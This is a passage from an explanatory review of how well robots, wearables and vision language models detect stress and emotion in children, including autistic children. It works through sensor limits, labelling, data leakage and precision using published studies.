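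The robot's moment-to-moment heart rate readings were poor. When the team sorted readings into low, medium and high heart rates, the robot chose the right category 48 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always answering "medium". It also placed 38 per cent of the high readings in the low category, probably because squeezing the robot briefly blocks blood flow in the hand. A child is likely to squeeze hardest when she is most anxious, and the software would then either discard the reading or risk getting it wrong. Datta and Frederiksen conclude that the prototype should not be the sole trigger for real-time responses to stress.

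| Sensor | Movement | Skin tone | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA electrodes | shifts the electrodes; exercise causes sweating | does not absorb the signal, which is electrical | no direct effect |
| Optical wristband (BVP, heart rate, HRV) | causes false or missing beats | pigment absorbs some light; studies disagree on how much this matters | little effect if the band fits closely |
| Skin thermometer | loosens contact | little effect | no direct effect, though sunshine warms the skin |
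| Pulse from video | increases error | error rises with darker skin | dim light is worst for darker skin; effects vary by method |
| Thermal camera | turns the nose out of view | little effect | works in the dark, unless the software needs an ordinary camera to find the face |
| Light sensor in a held robot | squeezing blocks blood flow | probably as for the wristband | the hand shades the sensor |

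The disagreement over wristbands may come from how researchers record skin tone. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* that none of the earlier studies had measured skin pigment, and they measured it in 28 adults with a colour meter.

### Arousal, bodily stress and felt stress

Even with a perfect sensor, a robot would still have to distinguish arousal, bodily stress and felt stress. Arousal is activation of the body, whatever the cause. Bodily stress is the body's response to a demand that strains it, and can include a release of cortisol. Felt stress is the person's experience of being under strain, which other people learn about mainly by asking. If a child sits quietly dreading the end of playtime, a wristband would probably register rest.

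Robot software can easily treat these as the same thing. *Sense4HRI* (Scheibl, Leichert and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for connecting body sensors to robots. Its demonstration uses a simple decision tree that checks a person's facial expression, then their heart rate, and outputs labels such as "calm_relaxed" or "stressed_anxious". As with the girl's frown and pulse in the memory game, only the face can distinguish anxiety from excitement in this tree.

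### Three months of smartwatch data

The largest direct comparison of device-measured stress with felt stress used data from students in the Netherlands. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students a consumer smartwatch, the Garmin Vivosmart 4, to wear for 85 days. Four times a day, the students rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7 in a phone survey. The stress analysis covered 730 students.

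The watch produces a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, based on heart rate, HRV and activity. The team averaged the scores from the 15 minutes before and after each survey, then compared each student's scores with that student's own ratings. When a student's rating rose by one point, the watch score rose by 0.49 points on average. Going from "not at all" to "very much" stressed would add about three points out of 100, while the model's typical error was about 22 points.

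The standardised association between the students' ratings and the watch scores was 0.026, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Time of day made far more difference, with scores almost 19 points higher at midday than in the morning. When time of day was left out, the students' ratings explained 0.1 per cent of the variation in the watch scores.

The relationship also varied between students. If this variation followed the bell curve the statistical model assumes, roughly a third of them would have had lower watch scores when they felt more stressed.

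The association stayed tiny in all 15 combinations of window length and timing that the team tried, from 15 minutes to four hours, so the choice of a half-hour window does not explain the weak result. The students were not simply answering at random either, since their ratings of how well they had slept had an association of 0.26 with the hours of sleep the watch recorded, ten times the figure for stress.

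Siepe and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the watch may be measuring arousal, which excitement also raises. *Are you stressed or just excited?* supports this. In that study, 95 students in the Netherlands reported their mood five times a day for 28 days. Higher Garmin stress scores were associated with energetic positive moods but not with negative ones. The researchers call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading.

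A person's body may also respond to something that doesn't affect how they feel. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which recently vaccinated people's heart rates and stress scores stayed high for some time, even among those who reported no side effects. The watch may have measured their bodies accurately without indicating how they felt.

There may also be problems with both the stress scores and the students' ratings. The company that designed the algorithm has not published enough detail to reproduce it. About 57 per cent of all scores fell between 0 and 25, which Garmin labels as rest, and many were exactly 25. The students' ratings made an association harder to detect, because they averaged only 2.4 out of 7 and came from a single question. The study also excluded people with moderate or severe depression. These limits make it unsafe to conclude that bodies and feelings are unrelated.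 But they do not justify using the stress score instead of asking people how they feel, since people use the score in everyday life.

### Why laboratories detect stress

Laboratory studies often report much better results, sometimes with the same watch. Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, had 60 people alternate between restful and mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin Vivosmart 4 and a chest strap that recorded the heart's electrical activity. Garmin's stress score differed significantly between the stressful tasks and rest, and correlated with heart rate and RMSSD from the chest strap.

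Participants in the same experiment also reported how stressed they felt. Heart rate had the strongest association with their answers, and Garmin's score had only marginal predictive value. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Laboratory studies usually count a person as stressed because she is doing a stressful task, so a detector succeeds if it recognises the task. The student study compared the watch's readings with how stressed people said they felt, which Garmin's score barely predicted in the laboratory either.

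Stress is also easier to detect in the laboratory because the stressor is strong, starts at a known time, and is usually compared with sitting still. In daily life, mild worries overlap with arousal from coffee, climbing stairs and conversation.

A stress detector can also misjudge many individuals even when the average difference between conditions is statistically significant. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* (Uendes, Antonides and colleagues, 2026) analysed heart recordings from 127 adults who did mental tasks, rested, walked, washed dishes and vacuumed. The average time between heartbeats was shorter during every mental task than at rest, and the differences were highly statistically significant. Yet some people's hearts slowed down, and the ranges for stress, rest and light activity overlapped extensively.

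The team trained models on 30-second stretches and tested them on people who were not in the training data. Given a stressful stretch and an unstressful one, the best model scored the stressful one higher 74 per cent of the time. At the team's chosen threshold, it flagged 80 per cent of the stressful stretches but also 49 per cent of the unstressful ones. It wrongly flagged 58 per cent of the stretches of walking and housework. Movement was not the only problem, because comparing stress only with sitting still raised the 74 per cent to just 77. The models also transferred poorly to a social stressor they had not been trained on, the minute after someone learns that she will have to sing. A child might feel a similar fear of embarrassment in front of a robot and her classmates.

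### What a personal baseline can fix

Children differ in their resting heart rates, so an obvious remedy is to compare each child with herself. The software records her usual value and how much it varies, then expresses a new reading as a distance from the usual:

adjusted reading = (new reading − her usual reading) ÷ her usual variation

If the girl in the memory game usually has a heart rate of 88 that varies by 6, a reading of 104 is above her normal rate by 2.7 times her usual variation. For a boy whose heart rate is usually 100 and varies by 8, the same reading is above normal by only 0.5 times his usual variation. A single threshold for both children would either miss her raised heart rate or flag him too often. Adjusting for each child's usual rate and variation removes much of the difference due to age and fitness, and it can also correct for a sensor that always reads a little high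 on one child's skin.

A baseline cannot identify the cause of the arousal. The girl's 2.7 would be just as high if she were delighted. The student study also shows that a baseline may add little to the link with felt stress. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* explains that Garmin's score already accounts for each user's physiological norm, and Siepe and colleagues then compared each student with her own average. After both adjustments, the association was still 0.026.

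Leaving out periods of movement has a similar limit. Garmin's algorithm already does this, but *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* cautions that posture and time of day may still affect the score. If a school records a baseline at nine in the morning, calm children could look stressed by noon.

Finding a true resting value is also hard. Garmin advises people to wear the watch at night, when stress is typically lowest, according to Gizmodo. A robot that meets a child at a hospital or school has no overnight readings. Its baseline may come from the first few minutes, when she is nervous or thrilled about meeting a robot, and her later excitement will then look normal. Even a controlled rest session may not be restful. One of the six adults in the study by Kaya and colleagues rated the rest day as more stressful than the day with the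 job interview.

A more ambitious kind of personalisation would learn how each child's body relates to her feelings. This might help some people, since some students' watch scores did rise with felt stress. But the software would need many readings paired with self-reports. The students could each give about 340 reports over three months, and a robot that collected as many from a child would have to ask her how she felt several hundred times before it could begin to infer her feelings from the readings.

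## Accuracy with children

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's output matches the reference label. A system can therefore score 90 per cent against a therapist's labels and much less against the child's own answers on the same recordings. The source of the labels varies widely among published figures for children.

### Whose judgement counts

Suppose the girl in the memory game goes quiet in the seventh round. She can say how she felt, which nobody else can observe directly. Her mother may know that she always goes quiet when she concentrates. A therapist has seen many children go quiet for many reasons. An annotator has never met her, but can replay the moment a month later and apply the same definitions to every child.

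Researchers often cannot ask autistic children what they feel. Wrobel and colleagues cite estimates that 25 to 30 per cent of autistic people speak very little or never develop speech. *Automatic Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (Landowska, Karpus and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 50 papers and found that the most common practice was to have skilled therapists annotate recordings of therapy sessions. In one study, caregivers' reports were consistent with therapists' about 83 per cent of the time. Another study, of children interacting with a robot, also collected the children's own reports, which only partly matched the therapists' labels. The researchers treated the therapists' labels as the truth because many autistic children find it hard to communicate what they feel. But when the child and the therapist disagree, a system trained this way is counted as wrong if its output matches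 the child's report.

*Using the power of memes* (2023) describes a workshop in which autistic children ended each session by choosing a sad, neutral or happy face on the built-in tablet of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper also took a picture of each child. Trainees later compared the child's choice with the expression in the picture and with the mood the robot had inferred. The children had only three faces to choose from, and some may have chosen the happy one to be polite, because they were giving their opinion of the session to the robot that had run it.

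Wrobel and colleagues recommend that researchers ask the child how they felt, have experts annotate the recordings, ask a caregiver who knows the child to check the annotations, and use what the child was reacting to as a further label. This is good advice for finding doubtful cases, but it leaves open which label to train on when the labels conflict.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Two people who label the same recordings will sometimes agree by luck, especially if both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

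kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The agreement expected by chance is the product of the two raters' rates of using a label, summed over all labels.

In an invented example, a mother and a therapist each watch 200 clips of one child and label every clip "distressed" or "not distressed". They agree on 166 clips, or 83 per cent.

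| | Distress is common | Distress is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Clips each adult labels "distressed" | 100 | 20 |
| Clips both label "distressed" | 83 | 3 |
| Clips only one of them labels "distressed" | 34 | 34 |
| Clips neither labels "distressed" | 83 | 163 |
| Observed agreement | 83% | 83% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.06 |

When distress is rare, the two adults' agreement comes mostly from clips in which neither sees distress. Of the 37 clips in which at least one of them sees it, they agree on only three. The 83 per cent consistency between caregivers and therapists could therefore be quite good or almost worthless, depending on how often the states they were judging occurred.

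Kappas are often modest even for material that is easier to rate than children's emotions. When Landowska and her colleagues selected papers for their review, four of them rated each title as irrelevant, somewhat relevant or strongly relevant. They shared a research question, but their agreement, on a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.54 in the first search and 0.61 in the second, which they describe as moderate.

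Disagreement between people also limits what a high score can show. If the mother and the therapist differ on 17 per cent of clips, a system that matches the therapist on 95 per cent has learned to judge the child as that therapist does, including on many of the clips the mother would judge differently.

### Growing bodies and spontaneous faces

Children's hearts beat faster than adults', and the normal range is wide. *Ordered interpersonal synchronisation in ASD children via robots* gives a heart rate of 95 beats a minute, plus or minus 30, for ages five to seven. The girl's reading of 104 would be unremarkable in a child that young. Some measures of heart rate variability differ far more between children. Barkana and colleagues list a reference range of 188 to 7,690 for low-frequency power at ages six to eight, so one healthy child's value can be 40 times another's. A threshold taken from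 adults, or even from other children, would be nearly meaningless for a measure that varies this much.

A young child's face also has different proportions from an adult's, so the baseline distances between facial landmarks differ. Children's expressions depend on more than the emotion. The full title of Grossard, Chaby and colleagues' *Children Facial Expression Production* (2018) lists age, gender, culture and the way researchers elicit the expression among the influences.

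There are few collections of children's faces, and many of the expressions in them are not spontaneous, as they would be in a playroom. For *The Child Emotion Facial Expression Set*, researchers recruited children aged four to six from a child acting agency in São Paulo and showed them cartoon excerpts that specialists had chosen to induce particular emotions. Inducing emotions is better than asking children to pose, but children signed to an acting agency are probably more at ease in front of a camera than most, and perhaps more expressive.

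Children's spontaneous expressions are harder to study, and Gaspar and Esteves note that natural data on them are rare. In *Preschooler's faces in spontaneous emotional contexts*, they recorded children during ordinary kindergarten activities and compared their faces with the adult prototypes. *Spontaneously Produced Facial Expressions in Infants and Children* covers several studies, including one of mothers and children discussing a topic they disagreed about and another of children's reactions to a frightening Internet prank. It concludes that children sometimes produce a prototypic expression when they are unlikely to be feeling the corresponding emotion. Of these situations, the conversations with mothers are the closest to a session with a social robot, because the partner is talking and the feelings are mild. In such a session, a classifier could identify a child's expression correctly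 and with high confidence even though the child did not feel the matching emotion.

Research with autistic children has had especially little data. In the first round of their search, Landowska and colleagues found only 17 studies that had tested a system with autistic children. Most involved between one and seven children, and none recruited more than 14 who were autistic. Girls made up 18 per cent of the participants in the studies that reported sex. The only open collection of recordings, from the deENIGMA project, covers 35 autistic children. Results from samples this small are a very weak guide to how accurately a robot will detect emotion in other autistic children.

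### Kaspar in four countries

EMBOA, the European project behind the Kaspar sessions described earlier, is the largest effort to find out what sensors can record from autistic children during sessions with a robot. The project recorded each child with cameras, microphones, an eye tracker and an Empatica E4 wristband, and Barkana and colleagues measured how often each channel gave usable data in the first round.

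| Channel | How much was usable | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Face | more than 80% of the session in 3 of 52 recordings; less than half in 36 | camera angle, thick glasses, long fringes, lowered heads, hands over the face |
| Gaze | detected for 29% of the time; steady fixations for less than 1% | head movements, distance from the tracker, dark rooms |
| Voice | 6% of the time | few speaking tasks, limited speech, other people's voices |
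| Wristband | none worn in 11% of sessions; 68% of recordings passed a quality check | refusal to wear it; poor signals |

Some of the obstacles came from the game itself. One activity asked children to touch their noses, which hid their faces from the camera. The face figures measure only how often FaceReader 9, a commercial program, found a face and returned an expression. The team could not estimate how often the expression was right because it had no reference labels for the children's emotions.

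The data were not missing at random, which makes the gaps more serious. Two children refused to go near Kaspar. The researchers rightly let children leave, and shortened sessions or skipped activities when a child showed distress, anger or shyness. As a result, the recordings contain the least material on the children a stress detector would most need to recognise.

The quality check on the wristband data creates a similar gap. The team calculated six features of each pulse recording, compared them with ranges from earlier studies, and counted the recording as good if at least four were within range. One of those studies was of American track and field athletes aged 18 to 33. A child under strain can have an unusual pulse even when the sensor is working well. If a whole recording looked like the fast, even pulse in the earlier worked example, three features would be too low: the overall variation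 in the intervals, RMSSD, and the share of successive intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds. At most three features would then be within range, so the team would discard the recording as poor data.

In a related study, Coskun, Uluer and colleagues (2022) tried to detect stress from pulse recordings of 21 of the project's children in three countries. They separated the variation in each child's heart rate into slow and fast fluctuations, called low-frequency and high-frequency power. Under stress, low-frequency power tends to rise and high-frequency power to fall. They concluded that the children were generally not stressed with Kaspar, and that a few began stressed and calmed down by the end.

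Barkana and colleagues are more cautious in their later account of the same work, reporting that the two measures conflicted in most cases. Adding skin conductance helped with particular children, but stress detection was still inaccurate. The reference standard was also weak, because both studies checked the pulse analysis against software that labelled the children's facial expressions. When the pulse analysis and the software agreed, both could have been wrong in the same direction, and a frightened child with a neutral expression would have counted as calm.

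By the end of a second round, EMBOA had recorded 65 autistic children aged two to twelve, 59 of them boys. Wrobel and colleagues published the resulting 44 guidelines in May 2026. They warn that a camera placed high above the face biases recognition towards anger, and one placed too low biases it towards surprise. A NAO standing on the floor looks up at almost every child, so relying on the robot's own camera introduces the bias towards surprise. Wrobel and colleagues also advise recording a resting baseline for the body signals, preferably in a room without the robot, which would keep the excitement of meeting it from affecting the baseline. They recommend using several channels because any one may fail, but as few devices as possible because each new one may put a child off, and they acknowledge that these two recommendations are in tension.

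Forty-eight master's and doctoral students rated an early version of the guidelines for clarity and usefulness, and three experts from the project assessed how the team had developed a later version. Neither evaluation measured whether following the guidelines makes recognition more accurate.

### Face models on children's faces

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in whose study NAO called 15 autistic children by name, also tested general-purpose face models on children. To check their automatic labelling before relying on it, they asked a clinical psychologist to label 100 photographs from a separate collection of autistic children's faces. They dropped some that were difficult to label, which left 61. The two existing classifiers matched the psychologist on 67 and 72 per cent of these. A plain average of the two matched on 73 per cent, and the team's weighted average on 90 per cent.

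The weighted version's 90.16 per cent matches 55 correct answers out of 61 photographs, but the other three methods' scores of 67.07, 71.95 and 73.17 per cent do not match any whole number out of 61. They match 55, 59 and 60 out of 82. The team may have scored the simpler methods on a larger set that still included harder pictures, in which case some of the improvement came from removing difficult faces. The safer estimate of an off-the-shelf model's accuracy on still photographs of autistic children is 67 to 73 per cent, and a moving child in a playroom is harder to read than a photograph.

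Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2015 system by Smitha and Vinod that was 94 per cent accurate on JAFFE, a standard collection of posed expressions, and 82 per cent accurate on autistic children. A 2025 model by Wang and colleagues, built for autistic children, reached 79 per cent from faces alone and 90 per cent when it also used speech.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported 96.2 per cent accuracy for their new model on the NAO recordings. The software found a usable face in 19,322 frames, 39.5 per cent of the total. Of these, 8,969 were automatically labelled neutral and 5,309 happy, compared with 152 for disgust and 79 for fear. A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore have matched the labels 46 per cent of the time.

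The model's scores are odd. A model that could not tell the seven categories apart would give each a score of one seventh, or 0.143, and the trained model's average scores ranged from 0.139 to 0.146. "Neutral" had the lowest average although it was by far the most common label, which is hard to reconcile with a model that reproduces the labels 96 per cent of the time. The team also does not describe how it divided the frames between training and testing.

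### When a model learns the child

How the data are divided between training and testing matters because of data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. Video is prone to leakage because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At 15 frames a second, they are only 67 milliseconds apart. If a team shuffles all the frames and sets aside a random fifth for testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent of test frames in an unbroken run have a near-copy in the training set, with a near-identical label.

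Leaving out the neighbouring frames would not be enough, because a model can also learn to recognise each child. In a hypothetical group of ten children, five usually smile and five usually look glum, and each is in their usual state 80 per cent of the time. A model that recognised the children by their hair and glasses, but detected nothing about their expressions, would score 80 per cent on a random split by predicting each child's usual state. With an eleventh child it would have to guess, and its score would fall to about 50 per cent.

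Leave-one-child-out testing ensures that a model is never tested on a child whose data it was trained on. With 15 children, the team trains the model on 14, tests it on the remaining child, and repeats this until every child has been the test case once. This requires 15 rounds of training, so teams with more data often divide the children into a few groups and leave out one group at a time, which also keeps the training and test children separate. The spread of the results matters as well as the average, since a system with a mean accuracy of 80 per cent may be right only 40 per cent of the time for one child.

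A random split measures how well a model does on new moments from children already in its training data, which is sometimes the right test. For a robot that meets a new child in a hospital, the relevant figure is accuracy on children left out of training. The study of adults' heart recordings during rest, mental tasks and housework, described earlier, tested its models on new people, with modest results. A much higher figure for a wristband tested on a handful of children is a reason to check how the data were split.

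### Pepper and the hearing tests

Uluer, Kose and colleagues (2021), in *Experience with an Affective Robot Assistant for Children with Hearing Disabilities*, used the robot Pepper to make hearing tests less stressful and less boring. Children listened to pairs of sounds and said whether they were the same or different. Sixteen children aged five to eight, all with a cochlear implant or hearing aid, took the test as a game on a tablet, once alone with the audiologist and once with Pepper also there to praise them. Only six took the conventional test, because the pandemic kept other families away.

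The children wore an E4 wristband. Audiologists and psychologists watched the videos and labelled moments as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and the team attached these labels to the wristband data from the same moments. It then split the data into one-second slices and trained several kinds of classifier. The table gives the results for the two the team selected for comparison.

| Question for the classifier | Everyday sounds | Tone patterns |
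|---|---|---|
| Was the child with the robot or only the tablet? | 99% | 99% |
| Was it the tablet or the conventional test? | 75% | 71–77% |
| With the robot: pleasant or unpleasant? | 77–79% | 46–52% |
| With the robot: pleasant, neutral or unpleasant? | 45–49% | 39–47% |

In the last row, the classifiers found on average 25 to 33 per cent of the cases in each category, no better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three. They detected almost perfectly whether Pepper was there, but could not sort the children's feelings into the three categories. They did better at telling pleasant from unpleasant moments during the everyday sounds, but not during the tone patterns. With the tablet alone, they separated neutral from unpleasant moments in 84 to 98 per cent of cases, though the experts had labelled very few such moments.

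Uluer and colleagues take the 99 per cent figure as a sign that the robot stimulated the children, and it may have. But each one-second slice of data contains only one or two heartbeats, too few to show variation between them, so the classifiers probably relied heavily on the levels of skin temperature and skin conductance. Those levels drift slowly and depend on the room, the day and how tightly someone fastened the strap. The team tested its classifiers by dividing the slices into three parts and does not mention keeping each child or session within one part. If slices from the same session fell in different parts, a classifier could have identified the session, and therefore whether Pepper was there. However, such leakage should also have made the tablet easy to distinguish from the conventional test, and the figure for that comparison was only about 75 per cent.

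The team made extra copies of cases from the rarer categories to balance the data. It avoided another form of leakage by doing this only in the training data, so no copy of a training slice could turn up in the test.

### When expression and feeling come apart in autism

Facial expressions are a doubtful guide to anyone's feelings, and autism adds further difficulties. According to Wrobel and colleagues, autistic children's expressions are about as intense as other children's, but the pattern of movement can differ. One study they cite compared autistic people classed as high-functioning with non-autistic people and found differences for disgust and sadness across the whole face, for joy in the upper and lower parts, and for surprise in the lower part. It found none for anger or fear. Other studies found that autistic children's expressions of positive and negative feelings differ less from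 each other, and that their faces and voices are less coordinated. This lack of coordination is a problem for any system that uses agreement between face and voice as a sign that its reading is right.

Many autistic children also look down or sideways when they speak, which turns their faces away from the camera. Some smile without feeling joy when left alone. Landowska and colleagues describe research on meltdowns, in which a child is overwhelmed. The research identified a nervous smile called "happily disgusted". A classifier with the usual seven categories may well score this smile as happy, and a robot that uses the score would continue the game while the child is overwhelmed.

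Body signals do not depend on expression or speech, but a stress threshold set on non-autistic children would flag some autistic children while they were sitting comfortably. One study found that autistic children had faster heart rates at rest than other children and less of the heart rate variation that goes with breathing. Many also had unusually high sympathetic activity. Landowska and colleagues found that researchers most often used body signals to tell happiness from a neutral state, although these signals mainly reflect arousal.

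### A model for each child

One response to the differences among autistic children is to build a model for each child. This idea dates back to at least 2008, when Liu and colleagues published a robot-based basketball game in which the robot estimated each autistic child's enjoyment and engagement and chose its behaviour accordingly. In a 2017 study with 36 children and a NAO robot, Rudovic and colleagues found that recognition of engagement has to be personalised for each child, especially across cultures. Their 2018 paper, *Personalized machine learning for robot perception of affect and engagement in autism therapy*, became the standard reference for the approach. Barkana and colleagues mention a later project by Shi and colleagues that developed personalised models for valence and arousal. They also report that an adaptive robot system by Alnajjar and colleagues (2021) improved attention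 in most of six autistic patients, though this result concerns attention rather than the system's ability to read feelings.

Models fitted to individual children solve some problems. They can learn, for instance, that a particular child flaps his hands when pleased. Barkana and colleagues list the need for such models among their main findings, and a single model for all autistic children seems unlikely to work well.

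As with a personalised stress detector, it is hard to get enough labelled examples from one child to train a personal model. A ten-minute session with Kaspar yielded about 36 seconds of the child's voice and often less than five minutes of usable footage of the face. The states that matter most are also rare. The automatic labels in the NAO study marked 79 frames as fear across 15 children, an average of about five frames, or a third of a second of video, per child. That is too little to train a personal model of fear, and deliberately frightening a child to get more would be wrong.

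For a child who speaks little, the labels also have to come from a parent or therapist, and the model will learn to reproduce that adult's reading of the child. For example, a boy may smile when he is anxious. If his therapist knows this and labels accordingly, a personal model can learn it and may then be useful to a substitute who has never met him. If the therapist takes the smile for pleasure, the model will repeat the mistake with every smile, and a test against the same therapist's labels will still show high accuracy.

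A personal model is trained on data from the child it will be used with, so it needs a different test from leaving one child out. Whole sessions can be left out instead, with the model trained on the first few visits and tested on a later day, when the strap sits differently and the child may be in another mood. A random split within one visit would leak information from the training data into the test, as before. In the EMBOA project, some children came only once and one came eleven times, so this test was possible for only some of them.

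## When a score is evidence about one child

When a hospital robot flags a girl playing a memory game as distressed, a nurse has to decide how far to believe it. She needs to know how often flags like this one are right. An accuracy figure doesn't measure that, even if it comes from a careful test on new children, because it averages over every moment in the test, including those the robot didn't flag.

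Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate is how common the state is among those tested. Together these three numbers fix the precision, which is the share of the system's flags that are right:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

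Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of distressed children and 10 per cent of calm ones. A hospital uses it on 1,000 children waiting for an injection, 500 of whom are distressed. A school uses it on 1,000 children in ordinary lessons, 20 of whom are distressed.

| | Waiting for an injection | Ordinary lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed children flagged | 450 of 500 | 18 of 20 |
| Calm children flagged | 50 of 500 | 98 of 980 |
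| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 16% |

The detector is equally accurate in both places, but in the school more than four flags in five are wrong, because the 980 calm children produce more false flags than the 20 distressed children produce correct ones. A teacher who knows that the detector catches 90 per cent of distressed children may assume that a flagged child has a 90 per cent chance of being distressed. This is the same mistake as inferring sadness from a frown because sad people often frown. A flag is still evidence of distress, since it raises the chance from 2 per cent to 16.

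### Thirty-six children and three picture cards

Published studies rarely give the counts needed for this calculation. *Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children* (Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, is an exception. It tested whether a vision language model could do part of a psychologist's work. A NAO robot had shown 36 children, about nine years old on average, three cards from the 1949 Child Apperception Test. The cards showed a tiger leaping at a monkey, a rabbit sitting on a bed and looking through an open door, and a puppy lying across a bigger dog in a bathroom. The robot asked what was happening, what had happened before and what would happen next.

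A psychologist marked each child's stories against the items in the test manual. One item, under "repression and denial", is whether the child leaves figures or objects out of the story. The VLM then received the card, the child's words and the manual's instructions, and judged the same items one at a time. It had no access to the child's face, voice or pulse.

When the model's input also included whether the child was a boy or a girl, it flagged 70 of the items that the psychologist had marked and missed 182. It also flagged 226 that the psychologist had not marked, and left the other 5,535 unmarked, as the psychologist had. These figures count scoring items, about 167 per child, rather than children.

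| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 252 ÷ 6,013 | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 70 ÷ 252 | 28% |
| False positive rate | 226 ÷ 5,761 | 4% |
| Accuracy | 5,605 ÷ 6,013 | 93% |
| Accuracy of a system that never flags anything | 5,761 ÷ 6,013 | 96% |
| Precision | 70 ÷ 296 | 24% |
| Kappa | (0.932 − 0.913) ÷ (1 − 0.913) | 0.22 |

The program's accuracy was 93 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored higher and been useless. Three of every four flags were wrong. Abbasi and colleagues use other denominators and report agreement of 82 per cent on the items that did not apply and 13 per cent on those that did, a figure they call "alarmingly low".

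The average child received about two correct flags and six wrong ones. An adult who followed up on every child with at least one flag would probably follow up on most of the 36.

The model also had a higher false positive rate for girls (4.7 per cent) than for boys (3.2 per cent), so its precision was lower for girls (21 per cent, against 27 per cent for boys). The gap was nearly as large when the prompt left out the child's gender, which suggests that the model was reacting to something in the stories. Abbasi and colleagues think girls may have told more expressive ones. The difference is statistically significant on their test, but the test treats all 6,013 items as independent when they came from only 17 girls and 19 boys, so a few talkative girls could account for much of it.

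A kappa of 0.22 is hard to judge because only one psychologist marked the stories, so we don't know how well two would agree. The experts who rated portraits for Hallmen and colleagues reached only 0.20 with each other on a similar scale, so some of the model's low agreement may be due to the material. Even perfect agreement with the psychologist would not show that a child who leaves out the monkey is repressing anything.

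The model was also small. Abbasi and colleagues chose a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA because they could run it on the university's own computers, which kept the children's words in-house. Its results are weak evidence of what current models could do. Stronger language models have done well on a related task. In *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children*, Louw, Sharratt and colleagues (2025) used one to score stories that preschool children told aloud, and it was comparable to a human expert at picking out the children who needed help. But those scores concerned narrative and comprehension, which an expert can check against the story itself. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) is closer to Abbasi's study because it applies open models of up to 70 billion parameters to transcripts of people talking about their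 lives, but it predicts scores on a well-being questionnaire rather than a psychologist's reading of a child.

Even if the model caught 90 per cent of the marked items instead of 28, with the same false positive rate, half its flags would be wrong because the base rate is low.

### Asking the child

The Cambridge group had begun with a simpler method. In *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?*, NAO read two standard questionnaires aloud to 28 children aged 8 to 13. On the Short Moods and Feelings Questionnaire, the child answers "not true", "sometimes" or "true" to statements about the past two weeks, such as "You felt lonely". On the Revised Child Anxiety and Depression Scale, the child rates how often they worry, panic or feel low. The children and their parents had also filled in this second scale online before the session. The team concluded that the robot's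 version seemed better than either online version at identifying children with problems.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. In *Analysing Children's Responses from Multiple Modalities During Robot-Assisted Assessment of Mental Wellbeing* (2024), Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues enlarged the study to 41 children and divided them into three groups by their answers to the mood questionnaire. When the robot asked the questions, the highest and lowest groups differed on every part of the anxiety and depression scale. When the children filled it in themselves online, the groups differed only on general anxiety and the total, and the parents' answers did not separate them at all. But the children had also given their mood answers to the robot, in the same session. A child who was gloomy or unusually frank that day would score high on both of the robot's questionnaires, but some children had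 filled in the online version more than three weeks earlier. The robot's version would therefore have separated the groups better even if children were no more open with a robot than with a form.

Abbasi, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions*, repeated the exercise over video calls with 40 other children, who each met the robot three times. A researcher decided when the robot moved on to its next line. Out of a possible 75 points for anxiety and depression, the children averaged 12.6 with the robot and 11.2 on the online form, and their parents' ratings of them averaged 9.1. The higher score with the robot could mean that children confided more in it. But the difference is small, given that individual scores typically varied by about ten points, and the parents were within earshot of the calls in case the connection failed.

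*Computational Audio Modelling for Robot-Assisted Assessment of Children’s Mental Wellbeing*, from the same group, describes models that sorted 26 children into higher and lower well-being by their voices during the picture task. The researchers found the voice useful, but said the features they had extracted were possibly "not sufficient on their own". The reference label was each child's score on the mood questionnaire, so the models could at best recover what the child was able to report.

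A child's answer and a model's score can be wrong in different ways. A child may answer to please the robot, misunderstand the question, or be ashamed. Adults know these problems from ordinary life and can allow for them, or ask a follow-up question, such as whether she felt lonely at school or at home. The girl can also correct herself. If a model flags her story for a missing monkey, an adult can reread the transcript, but the girl can't explain the flag because she didn't know she was giving grounds for one.

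How strongly a model's flag or a child's own statement supports a conclusion depends on how much more likely it is when the state is present than when it is absent. The Cambridge model flagged 28 per cent of the items that the psychologist had marked and 4 per cent of those the psychologist had not, a ratio of about seven. The questionnaire studies had no independent check on the children's feelings, so there is no matching figure for "I felt lonely". About one in four of the model's flags were right, and it seems likely that a child who tells a robot "I felt lonely" is lonely more often than that.

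Denials are less reliable. A child told at home to keep quiet will say she is fine, and so will a child who is fine, so the answer does little to tell them apart. A score could help here if it were accurate. In most other cases where a weak score contradicts what a child has said, the child's word is the better evidence.

### Predicting an event that adults can see

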